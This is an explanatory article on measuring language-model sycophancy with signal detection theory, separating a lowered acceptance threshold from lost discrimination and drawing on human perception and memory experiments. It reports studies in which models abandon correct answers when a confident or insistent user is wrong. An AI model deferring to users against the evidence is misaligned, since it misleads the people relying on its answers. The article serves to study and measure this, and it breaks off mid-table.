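# Threshold Shifts and Lost Discrimination in Language Models' Responses to Framing and Pressure

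## What signal detection theory separates

Large language models often change an answer when only the wording around the question has changed. A user who sounds sure of something is one of the more reliable triggers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. Each question came either alone or with a correct or incorrect opinion from the user, phrased in 21 ways. All 14 models scored highest when the opinion was correct and lowest when it was incorrect. The phrasing "I am not very sure that the answer is X" affected the models least, whether X was correct or incorrect.

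Accuracy falls when a confident user is wrong, and there are at least two possible explanations. The model may need less evidence to agree with someone who sounds sure, but still tell good answers from bad ones just as well. Or the confident remark may make the model worse at telling them apart. An accuracy score alone can't show which explanation is correct. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, measures the two effects separately.

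Here, framing means changing how a question or request is worded without changing the facts that bear on the right answer. Persuasion means any attempt to change an answer, whether by argument, new evidence or insistence alone, so unlike framing it can give the model something new to consider. Persuasion can also change answers without adding anything new. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models switch answers and lowered their accuracy.

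Sycophancy is giving a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants. The evidence matters because a confident user may know something, and a model that never changed its answers would not be useful. Seo and colleagues define sycophancy more broadly, as any change to a factual answer in response to the user's opinion, which is a fault when the user is wrong but not when the user is right. Averaged over nine topics, models gave up about 20% of the answers they had got right on their own when the user was wrong, and corrected about 53% of the answers they had got wrong when the user was right.

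### Evidence, a threshold and two rates

The theory comes from radar. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer should decide whether a fluctuating voltage is noise alone or noise plus a signal. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green turned the mathematics into a theory of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021).

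A radar operator sees a blip and has to decide whether it is a plane. The number of planes the operator catches is a poor measure of skill, since an operator who reports every blip catches them all. We also need to know how often the operator reports a plane when there is none.

The same goes for a language model that judges whether claims are true. If "true" is the positive response, true claims are the signal trials and false claims are the noise trials. The theory assumes that the model has some amount of evidence for each claim, which we can picture as a single number. True claims produce higher numbers on average, but some are obscure and produce weak evidence, and some false claims sound plausible and produce strong evidence. If we plot the evidence for true claims and for false claims as two bell curves on the same line, the curves overlap.

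In a person, this evidence is a private feeling, such as how loud a tone seems or how familiar a face is. In a model, researchers can choose a quantity they can measure directly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) used the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer. Cacioli calls the comparison with a human observer functional rather than literal, because the theory is used to break performance into components and need not describe how the model works internally.

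Because the curves overlap, no rule gets every claim right. The model needs a threshold, the amount of evidence it requires before it answers "true". Each answer then has one of four possible outcomes.

| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true (signal trial) | Hit | Miss |
| Claim is false (noise trial) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the model calls true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that it calls true. H and F determine the other two rates in the table, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

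On the graph, H is the area under the true-claim curve above the threshold, and F is the corresponding area under the false-claim curve. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the model accepts more true claims and more false ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that the only way to raise H while reducing F is to make the curves overlap less.

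### From the two rates to d' and c

The theory uses the z transform to get from the rates back to the curves. For any proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84.

Suppose the model calls 80% of true claims true and 20% of false claims true. If 80% of the true-claim curve is above the threshold, then the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of that curve. If 20% of the false-claim curve is above the threshold, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above that curve's centre. The two centres must then be 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 standard deviations apart. This distance is the sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

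d' = z(H) − z(F)

A d' of 0 means the model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. If the model has no bias towards either answer and half the claims are true, a d' of 1 corresponds to 69% correct, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two centres:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

In the example, the threshold is at the midpoint, so c is 0. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint and the model is biased toward answering "true". A positive c means it is biased toward answering "false". Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c, so anyone comparing published values has to check which version each paper uses.

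These formulas assume that both curves are normal and have equal variance. A single pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption, and unequal variance is common for language models.

With d' fixed, each threshold gives a pair of values for H and F. Plotting H against F for every threshold, with F on the horizontal axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. For a d' of 1.68, the curve passes through the (F, H) points (.05, .52), (.20, .80) and (.50, .95). A change in threshold moves the model along this curve, while a change in sensitivity moves it to a different curve. When d' is 0, the curve is the diagonal, where H equals F.

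The area under the curve also measures sensitivity. It is the proportion of times the observer would pick the signal if a signal item and a noise item appeared side by side. Researchers can trace the curve without changing the observer's threshold by asking for graded ratings instead of a yes or no. Each boundary between adjacent ratings acts as a threshold, so a four-point scale gives three points on the curve.

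The formulas for d' and c fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when the test is short or the observer says yes to nearly everything. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to both the number of signal trials and the number of noise trials, before the rates are calculated. A model that calls all 50 true claims true then gets an H of 50.5/51, or .990, instead of 1. Proponents recommend applying the correction to all the data, even when no rate is 0 or 1.

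Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, tested this correction on simulated experiments with known values of d', running 10,000 for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule was usually less biased than the main alternative, which adjusts only the rates of 0 and 1, and it always underestimated d' on average. But the bias under either rule grew quickly as the simulated observer became readier to say yes. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of .95 and 100 trials, the alternative rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. In studies of framing, wording that only makes a model say yes to almost everything can therefore appear to have reduced its sensitivity as well.

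### Two frames with the same accuracy

This example tests the model under three conditions, each with equal numbers of true and false claims. In the neutral condition, the model sees only the claim. In frame X, the user confidently endorses every claim. In frame Y, the user surrounds every claim with a long, irrelevant story. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for real data.

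| Condition | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, false claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Frame X | .95 | .50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 72.5% | 50% |
| Frame Y | .725 | .275 | 1.20 | 0 | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Both frames cut accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. Under frame X, the drop comes almost entirely from a shift in the threshold. The model accepts nearly every true claim but also half of the false ones, and d' barely changes. If only the threshold had moved, a false-alarm rate of .50 would have come with a hit rate of .954, and the actual hit rate is .95. Under frame Y, the threshold stays at the midpoint while the curves move closer together, so the model makes more errors of both kinds. If the model could compare a true and a false claim side by side, it would pick the true one about 88% of the time in the neutral condition, 88% under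 frame X and 80% under frame Y.

Accuracy can also differ between people who discriminate about equally well. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) compares two hypothetical people on a face memory test. One scores 84%, with a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16. The other scores 74%, with rates of .98 and .50. Both have a d' of about 2. The second person scores lower because they are much more willing to say that a face is familiar.

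The problem is worse if the test contains only false claims, because separating a threshold shift from a loss of sensitivity also requires responses to true claims. Accuracy on such a test falls to 50% under frame X and to 72.5% under frame Y, as the last column of the table shows. These figures don't establish that both frames do the same kind of damage and X does more of it, though that is the natural reading. The model in frame X has a false-alarm rate of .50 and still discriminates well, but a model that flips a coin on every claim would have the same false-alarm rate, with a hit rate of .50 and a d' of 0. Likewise, a false-alarm rate of .275 could come from the reduced sensitivity in frame Y, or from a model as sensitive as in the neutral condition with a slightly lower threshold (H would then be .86 and c about −0.24).

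Wixted describes testing items of only one kind as a surprisingly common mistake, and it also occurs in research on sycophancy. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added incorrect suggestions to a set of exercises and found that every configuration lost accuracy. This is good evidence that incorrect suggestions do harm, but without a matching set of correct suggestions, it doesn't show whether the models became too ready to agree or worse at judging the suggestions. Seo and colleagues collected data that can distinguish the two by testing correct and incorrect opinions on the same questions. A benchmark mentioned in *AfriSyCo* (2026) also does this, scoring resistance to misleading pressure separately from the ability to accept genuine corrections.

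### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If the threshold has moved, one can try to move it back. Under frame X, an instruction that made the model require more evidence and returned c to 0 would raise accuracy to about 79%, almost the neutral level, because the model has lost hardly any ability.

The same instruction would do harm under frame Y. The threshold there is already at the midpoint, which is the best place for it when true and false claims are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If the instruction raised c to 0.5, the hit rate would drop from .725 to .54 and the false-alarm rate from .275 to .14, and overall accuracy would fall from 72.5% to about 70%. But on a test made only of false claims, the score would rise from 72.5% to 86%. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that the instruction had worked, when it had only made the model less likely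 to accept any claim, true or false.

The same problem arises in quality control, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they become less able to see faults. They add that this finding led to remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause.

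Cacioli makes the same argument for language models. A model that cannot tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones needs better training data or a better architecture, while one that can, but reports its confidence badly, needs only recalibration. Cacioli illustrates this with two small open models answering trivia questions. A standard calibration score ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct above Mistral-7B-Instruct, but Mistral had higher sensitivity (1.97 against 1.39 on a version of d' that allows for unequal variance) and a lower threshold. Cacioli concludes that Mistral needed a threshold adjustment rather than more capability.

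The logic is sound, but the example is less reliable than it looks. Mistral's figure depended heavily on how Cacioli grouped the confidence scores, and it dropped to about 1.5 under a different grouping that Cacioli considers more reliable. The area under the ROC curve, which assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions, reversed the models' order, with Llama at .77 and Mistral at .71. On that measure Mistral discriminated less well, and adjusting its threshold would not have fixed that.

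## Theory: what the measures can and cannot tell apart

The ranking of Cacioli's two models reversed when the measure changed, because each measure rests on different assumptions about the evidence. Those assumptions matter even more when a user is pressing for an answer. A negative c doesn't always mean the model is doing something wrong, and d' can fall without the model becoming a worse judge.

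### When lowering the threshold is the right thing to do

Most people need less evidence to accept a claim from someone who is usually right, and signal detection theory gives the exact amount. Let agreeing with the user be the positive response, so that the user is right on signal trials and wrong on noise trials. Measure the evidence, x, from the midpoint between the two curves, which puts their centres at +d'/2 and −d'/2. The height of the signal curve at x divided by the height of the noise curve is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often that evidence turns up when the user is right. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is

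e^(−(x − d'/2)²/2) / e^(−(x + d'/2)²/2) = e^(d'x)

Before weighing any evidence of its own, the observer may also know how often users are right. The prior odds are the probability that the user is right divided by the probability that the user is wrong. If the observer's evidence is independent of the user's claim, Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds that the user is right = prior odds × e^(d'x)

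When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the observer should agree whenever these odds are better than even. Taking logarithms, that happens when x is above

c = −ln(prior odds) / d'

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), applies the same formula to a person who gets advice from an imperfect machine.

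Suppose a model has a d' of 1.5 and its users are right 75% of the time. The prior odds are 3 to 1, so the ideal c is −(ln 3)/1.5, or −0.73. Moving the threshold from the midpoint to this value raises H from .77 to .93 and F from .23 to .49. The model now accepts about half of its users' false claims, but its accuracy rises from 77% to 82% because true claims are three times as common as false ones. Agreeing with everything would score 75%, so the model does better by combining its own evidence with the user's view than by relying on either alone.

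The same model gives the user's view exactly the weight the evidence warrants. Yet on a test in which the user is always wrong, its accuracy would drop from 77% to 51%, and a researcher would probably call it sycophantic.

Because d' is in the denominator of the formula for the ideal c, a model that is worse at telling true claims from false ones should move its threshold further. With the same users, the ideal c is −1.46 for a model with a d' of 0.75 and −0.37 for one with a d' of 3. So a weak model that shifts more than a strong one isn't necessarily more sycophantic. The ideal threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a false claim is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold goes back to the midpoint, since that ratio cancels the 3-to-1 odds.

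Reacting to a user's tone can also be reasonable. If confident users are right 90% of the time and hesitant ones 60%, the ideal thresholds for a d' of 1.5 are −1.46 and −0.27. Seo and colleagues found that a hesitant phrasing moved models least, which is the right direction if hesitant users are less reliable. Whether the models shift by the right amount depends on how well confidence predicts accuracy among their users.

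The independence assumption is the weakest part of the derivation. A user and a model that picked up the same misconception from the same websites will tend to be wrong about the same claims, so the user's agreement is weaker evidence than the 75% figure suggests. The false claims such users endorse will also look more plausible to the model than false claims in general. On those claims the two curves are closer together and d' is lower, even though the user's presence hasn't affected the model's judgment.

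People usually move their thresholds too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had 113 people judge whether images contained more orange or more blue dots, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The gap between their thresholds after "orange" and "blue" advice was about half the ideal gap given by the formula. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable. A model trained never to give way could also move its threshold too little.

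Applying the formula requires knowing how often users are right, and for moral questions there may be no agreed way to find out. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing a model's own probability estimates for an outcome under three conditions. The prompt contains nobody's opinion in the first, a named third party who believes the outcome will happen in the second, and a user who believes it in the third. The tasks are forecasting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether they are culturally acceptable.

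Atwell and colleagues measure the change in log-odds, the same unit as ln(prior odds), so a user who is right 75% of the time warrants a change of 1.10. Any movement beyond what a third party's opinion produces counts as sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini moved 0.40 towards the user's opinion and 0.32 towards a third party's. Llama 3.2 1B moved 1.16 towards the user's and slightly away from a third party's. Without the third-party condition, Llama's shift would look like a reasonable response to a fairly reliable user. The size of these shifts depends on the method. When they asked each question five times with some randomness in the answers, Llama's shift towards the user fell to 0.51. The comparison also assumes that a user knows no more than a stranger, which often isn't true.

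Atwell and colleagues' second metric tests whether the user's opinion makes the model's beliefs less coherent. They ask the model how likely the outcome is before any evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. Bayes' rule turns these answers into the probability the model ought to state, and the metric is the distance between that and the probability it does state. This target leaves out the user's opinion, so the metric would count even an ideal adjustment for a reliable user's opinion as an error.

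BASIL reports that the user's opinion generally moved the model's estimate further from the target when the estimate was already too high, and usually moved it closer when the estimate was too low. The first result is almost guaranteed, because the analysis covered cases in which the opinion had raised the estimate, and raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error. The models' estimates were also about 0.3 away from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, before anyone gave an opinion. BASIL is useful for questions without agreed answers, but hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated without such answers, so it can't show whether a user's opinion has changed a model's ability to discriminate.

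### Users who are right and users who are wrong

An experiment has to test both true and false claims, and apply the same pressure when the user is right and when the user is wrong. It also needs both kinds of trial without the pressure, because a single value of c doesn't show that the threshold has shifted.

Keeping the pressure the same means using every wording with both true and false claims. Suppose a confident tone moves a model's c by −0.5, a hesitant tone moves it by +0.5, and its d' is 1.5 throughout. If the researcher writes all the true claims in a confident tone and all the false ones in a hesitant tone, H is .89, F is .11 and d' comes out at 2.5. With the tones swapped, d' comes out at 0.5, although the model discriminates equally well in both experiments. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015)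 describes this mistake in perception research. In its example, two objects move towards each other and either bounce or pass through, and a sound at the moment they meet makes people report a bounce more often. If only the bounces come with a sound, people seem to have become better at telling the two apart.

Experiments in which a user disputes the model's answer have a further problem. The signal trials are the questions the model got wrong and the noise trials are the ones it got right, so the model's first answers have already sorted the questions by difficulty. In Seo and colleagues' data, models on average corrected 53% of their wrong answers and gave up 20% of their right ones. Treating these as the hit and false-alarm rates gives a d' of 0.92 and a c of 0.38. The positive c suggests that the models were, if anything, reluctant to adopt the user's answer, but the hits come from questions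 the models had first got wrong, where their evidence was probably poor. A better baseline would present the same rival answer without attributing it to the user, for instance as an answer that somebody once wrote down.

The values of c and d' also depend on which response counts as positive. Take the ideal observer from before, with a d' of 1.5 and users who are right 75% of the time, and suppose that users endorse half the claims and dispute the other half. If the positive response is agreeing with the user, c is −0.73 and d' is still 1.5, which shows a bias towards the user. If the positive response is calling the claim true, the threshold goes down when the user endorses the claim and up when the user disputes it. The formula for overall rates in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* then gives an H of .825 and an F of .175, so c is 0 and d' is 1.87, and the same answers show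 that the user's help made the model more accurate.

### Has the threshold moved, or has the evidence?

c is the position of the threshold relative to the curves. If both curves slide up and the threshold stays put, c changes exactly as it would if the threshold had come down.

Witt and colleagues make this argument with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. The illusion is a standard example of a perceptual effect, and many researchers had assumed that such effects change d' and that changes in c reflect decisions. On that assumption, the illusion should change d'.

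To test this, Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines as "long" (7 cm) or "short" (5 cm). Perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the tails made it 13% longer or shorter. The observers always used the same rule, answering "long" whenever the line looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed c but not d'. When they reran the simulation with tails that changed the rule but not perceived length, they got similar values.

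If outward tails add 0.8 cm to both lines and the threshold stays at 6 cm, the curves are centred on 5.8 and 7.8 cm. The long line is then 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold and the short line is 0.17 below it, so H is .93 and F is .43. If the tails instead lower the threshold to 5.2 cm and leave the curves at 5 and 7 cm, the distances are the same. H and F are therefore the same too, and no number of yes-or-no answers could separate the two accounts.

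A confident user might likewise make every claim seem more plausible to a model, or might lower the plausibility the model requires to accept a claim. The distinction doesn't affect whether the shift is rational, because the ideal observer gives the same answers whether it adds 1.10 to the log-odds of every claim or lowers its threshold by 1.10. It matters more when choosing a remedy. If the user has made claims seem more plausible, an instruction to be stricter may correct the model's yes-or-no answers, but the model could still state inflated probabilities and reason from them.

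The exception is a manipulation that can move only the signal curve, as might happen when people listen for a tone that is either present or absent. An effect on perception then does change d', and c reflects decisions alone. This exception doesn't apply to judging whether claims are true or false, because a user's confidence can move the curves for both kinds of claim.

Later studies of perception have accepted the argument and looked for extra measurements to get around it. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) had people judge whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined point, which was on its right in some trials and on its left in others, so that the same tilt called for opposite keys. A preference for one key then pulls the judged tilt in opposite directions in the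 two kinds of trial, while a distortion in how the tilt looks pulls it the same way in both. Of 32 people, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a bias in how they chose.

A researcher could do something similar with a language model by asking on some trials whether a claim is true and on others whether it is false. If the model tends to say yes, the two wordings will give contradictory results. The model will favour the claim under both wordings if the user has made it seem more plausible, but also if the model sides with the user without finding the claim any more plausible. Linares and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since a person might prefer to answer "clockwise" whichever key that requires. They added a task in which people said only whether the pattern was aligned with the imagined point, and the estimates of perceptual bias from the two tasks correlated at .81.

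Another approach is to ask for something other than a choice. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) biased people's judgments of line length in three ways: with the Müller-Lyer illusion, by making one answer correct more often, and by punishing one kind of error more heavily. After each line disappeared, participants learned whether they had to classify it or reproduce its length. All three methods moved c, the punishments most. Only the illusion changed the reproduced lengths, with an effect of 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 and −0.12 for the other two. People can evidently answer "long" more often without seeing longer lines.

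The equivalent for a language model would be to ask for a probability on some trials and a verdict on others. This works only if the model's tendency to please doesn't also affect the probabilities, and we have no particular reason to be sure that it doesn't.

Witt and colleagues criticised an earlier experiment with the bouncing objects for concluding, from a change in c alone, that the sound affected people's decisions and not what they saw. In later work, *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli*, people listened for a faint tone while watching the objects. They mostly reported a bounce when they thought they had heard the tone, whether or not there had been one. This supports the original conclusion, which may have been right even if a change in c alone could not establish it.

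*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* points out that only a direct measure of the internal state can determine the absolute positions of the curves and the threshold. Such a measure is hard to get from a person, but researchers can try to get one from a language model by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

### When a threshold shift looks like lost sensitivity

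The formula for d' assumes that both curves are equally wide. Suppose instead that noise trials have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while signal trials have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. With the threshold at 1.5, H is .50 and F is .07, and the formula gives a d' of 1.50. If the threshold drops to 0, H is .88 and F is .50, and d' is 1.20. The curves haven't moved, but the threshold shift alone has lowered d' by a fifth, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

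For a threshold at any point t, z(H) is (1.5 − t)/1.25 and z(F) is −t, so

d' = z(H) − z(F) = 1.2 + 0.2t

The computed d' falls by 0.2 for each standard deviation that the threshold falls. If signal trials are less variable than noise trials, the error is reversed, and the computed d' rises as the threshold falls. With a signal standard deviation of 0.8, the same drop in threshold from 1.5 to 0 would raise the computed d' from 1.50 to 1.88, and user pressure would seem to have improved the model's discrimination.

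Collecting more data doesn't help. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that unequal variance biases sensitivity scores based on a single pair of rates, and that the bias stays however many trials there are. The usual replacement is d_a, which divides the distance between the centres by a kind of average of the two spreads:

d_a = (distance between centres) / √((noise variance + signal variance)/2)

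In the example, d_a is 1.33 wherever the threshold is. Computing it requires the ratio of the noise standard deviation to the signal standard deviation, here 0.8. This ratio is the slope of the straight line formed by plotting z(H) against z(F) for several thresholds. Researchers have measured it in language models as well as in people. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein recount in *Empirical Recognition Memory Data Reveal Type-I Error Rates of Different Sensitivity Measures* that in simulations of memory tests, every commonly used sensitivity score mixed in some bias, and only a version of d_a avoided this.

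All-or-none deference produces a similar illusion by another route. On some proportion of trials, q, the model accepts whatever the user urges without weighing the evidence, and on the rest it judges as it always did. The rates become

H under pressure = q + (1 − q)H
F under pressure = q + (1 − q)F

With H = .80, F = .20 and deference on half the trials (q = .5), the new rates are .90 and .60, and d' drops from 1.68 to 1.03. If q is .2, d' is 1.35, and if q is .8, it is 0.76. The answers as a whole separate true from false claims less well, but on the trials where the model doesn't defer, it discriminates as well as before. Improving the model's knowledge would do little for the deferred trials, and so would instructing it to require more evidence, because its answers there don't depend on the evidence.

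A pure threshold shift that raised F to .60 would have brought H to about .97 instead of .90. An experiment with 50 signal trials could easily miss this difference, because the standard error of H is about .04. With 200 trials, the standard error would be about .02. A quick check needs only the two pairs of rates. Deference shrinks misses and correct rejections by the same factor, so (1 − H)/(1 − F) stays at .25 in this example, whereas a pure threshold shift would lower it to .07.

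Bartlett and McCarley tested two models of this kind on their data. In the coin-flip model, a person who disagrees with the aid picks between the two answers at random, and so defers half the time. In the probability-matching model, the person defers as often as the aid is right, here 93% of the time. Probability matching predicted people's sensitivity best, but it predicted much more extreme values of c than people showed. Neither model fits, so it remains unclear how people combined the advice with what they saw. Bartlett and McCarley also warn that any strategy in which people tend to agree with the aid will produce different values of c after its two kinds of advice, so a difference in c doesn't prove that anyone moved a threshold.

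A full ROC curve can separate a threshold shift from lost discrimination better than a single pair of rates can. The researcher first traces the curve without pressure, using graded ratings, and then checks whether the rates under pressure fall on it. If they do, a threshold shift can explain them, whatever the variances. If they fall below it, the shape of the curve under pressure helps explain why. The following table gives the hit rates at two points on each curve, starting from a neutral d' of 1.68. It assumes that a deferring model gives its top rating on the deferred trials.

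| What the pressure did | H where F = .60 | H where F = .20 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the threshold only | .97 | .80 | .88 |
| Lowered d' to 1.03 | .90 | .57 | .77 |
| Caused deference on half the trials | .90 | .20 | .60 |

The last two rows are identical at an F of .60. They differ at stricter rating cutoffs, because a model that has only lost sensitivity still gives its highest ratings mostly to true claims. The deferring model gives its top rating to half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so its curve follows the diagonal until F reaches .50 and then rises above it. If the ratings on deferred trials were scattered over the whole scale instead, the curve would look much more like an ordinary loss of sensitivity.

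All-or-none deference is equivalent to a threshold that is in its usual place on some trials and infinitely low on others. A threshold that varies more mildly from trial to trial also lowers d', because its variation adds to the spread of both curves. If the threshold had a standard deviation of 1, it would reduce a d' of 1.68 to 1.19.

### What other scores assume

Some researchers avoid d' because it assumes normal curves, and use simpler scores such as H − F or H/F. These scores also make assumptions, which are usually less plausible. In the first three rows below, the model's d' stays at 1.68 and only its threshold changes.

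| Case | H | F | d' | H − F | H/F | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | .52 | .05 | 1.68 | .47 | 10.3 | .88 |
| Threshold at the midpoint | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | .60 | 4.0 | .88 |
| Low threshold | .95 | .50 | 1.68 | .45 | 1.9 | .88 |
| Deference on half the trials | .90 | .60 | 1.03 | .30 | 1.5 | .60 |

With equal numbers of true and false claims, H − F equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it falls when the threshold moves away from the midpoint in either direction. It would measure sensitivity independently of the threshold if the ROC curve were a straight line parallel to the diagonal, which requires evidence spread evenly over a range rather than clustered around a centre.

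The ratio H/F is worse for judging remedies. It stays constant only along a straight line through the origin, and on a realistic curve it keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the threshold of the model in the table rose until it accepted only one false claim in a thousand, it would accept about 8% of the true ones, and its ratio would be about 80. Ranking remedies by this ratio would therefore favor those that made the model least likely to accept any claim, true or false.

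The area under the full ROC curve needs neither assumption. In a comparison of methods for experiments with confidence ratings, *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* found area-based measures the most consistent. But the area goes down both when a model loses sensitivity and when it defers, and two curves that cross can have the same area. It also needs graded ratings. A′ estimates the area from one pair of rates, but it requires the assumptions that the full curve avoids. Verde and colleagues preferred an area based on fitted normal curves.

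Rates close to 0 or 1 make d' unreliable, even with the log-linear correction. If a model accepts 80% of true claims and no false ones, the corrected d' is 2.8 with 20 trials of each kind and 3.6 with 200 of each. Comparing d' between a long test and a short one is therefore risky when a rate is extreme. A single answer also changes d' more when a rate is near 0 or 1. With 100 noise trials, going from one false alarm to two lowers the uncorrected d' by 0.27, while going from 50 to 51 lowers it by 0.03. Strong models often have rates this extreme on easy questions, and the best remedy is to give them harder ones.

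Pooling unlike items can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a d' of 1.68 on both history and medicine, but is strict about medicine (H = .52, F = .05) and lax about history (H = .95, F = .50). Pooling the answers gives an H of .73, an F of .28 and a d' of 1.22. User pressure that lowered the threshold for history but not medicine would reduce the pooled d', even though the model could discriminate as well as before on each subject. Pooling answers across models or question wordings has the same effect.

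One solution is to calculate d' separately for each subject, model and wording and then average the results, but this leaves fewer trials for each calculation, which makes extreme rates more common and the corrections more important. A statistical model fitted to all the answers at once, with a separate threshold for each subject and wording, avoids most of this trade-off. However, it needs the individual answers, and published papers often give only the averages.

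## Experiments on human perception, memory and judgment

Psychologists have been separating thresholds from sensitivity in people since the 1950s, usually with access to the individual answers. More than once, a treatment seemed from accuracy scores to have improved or damaged people's judgment, but reanalyzing the answers suggested that it had mostly changed what they were willing to say. Other researchers have disputed some of these reanalyses.

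### Paying people to say yes

The first experiments tested whether the two quantities can vary independently. An older theory treated detection as all-or-none. The observer detects the stimulus on a proportion p of signal trials and guesses "yes" at some rate g on every other trial, so the hit rate H is p + (1 − p)g and the false-alarm rate F is g. These equations have the same form as those for all-or-none deference, and they make the ROC curve a straight line.

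Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, had observers look for a brief spot of light on an evenly lit background, and changed the rewards and penalties for each kind of answer. When the payoffs favoured saying yes, observers said it more often whether or not the light was present, and their hit and false-alarm rates followed a bowed curve instead of a straight line. Green and Swets describe similar experiments with faint tones in their textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). One series varied how often the tone was present, from 10% to 90% of trials, and another varied the payoffs. A single value of d', which measures how well observers can tell the tone from the noise, described the results fairly well, as expected, because the tone and the background noise never changed. Observers moved their thresholds in the right direction but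 avoided the extremes, much as people do when they get advice from a machine.

Swets, Tanner and Birdsall (1961), in *Decision processes in perception*, tested the all-or-none theory in another way. The signal appeared in one of four time intervals, and observers gave a first and a second choice. If observers who missed the signal had no information about it, their second choices would be right a third of the time. After a wrong first choice, second choices were right clearly more often, so these observers still had some information about the signal.

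Luce (1963) replied in *A threshold theory for simple detection experiments* that an all-or-none theory can still hold if noise also sometimes triggers a detection. The ROC curve is then two straight lines that meet at a corner, which is hard to distinguish from a smooth curve with only a few data points. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that incentives can change answers without changing sensitivity than that sensory evidence follows a bell curve.

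A high threshold for reporting a word can be mistaken for a failure to perceive it. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) recounts a 1949 study in which McGinnies reported that people needed longer exposures to recognise taboo words than neutral ones. Their skin responses rose even when they hadn't reported the word, which seemed to mean that the mind was keeping upsetting words out of consciousness. Critics replied a year later that a student who half-sees an obscenity will want to be quite sure of it before saying it aloud in front of a professor. Hypnosis raises the opposite worry, because hypnotised witnesses tend to report more. A researcher who counts only the true memories will conclude that hypnosis improves recall, even if it only makes people readier to report.

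### Was the memory lost, or the answer biased?

Sincere eyewitnesses can also give wrong answers because of something they heard later. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, showed people slides in which a red car stopped at a stop sign or a yield sign before an accident. A later question mentioned one of the signs in passing, and people then chose between two slides, one with each sign. Of those whose question had named the sign they saw, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the other sign.

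People who had forgotten the sign would have guessed and scored 50%. A score of 41% means the suggestion drew some people to the wrong slide. It might have replaced their original memory, or given them a reason to choose the suggested sign whatever they remembered.

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading postevent information and memory for events*, separated these possibilities by leaving the suggested item out of one version of the test. Participants saw slides of a maintenance man who steals from an office and handles, for example, a hammer. A written account then called the tool a screwdriver for some participants and only a tool for the others. In one version of the test, participants chose between the hammer and the screwdriver. In the other, they chose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had seen or read about. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly, across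 six experiments.

| Options at the test | Not misled | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Original item and suggested item | 72% | 37% |
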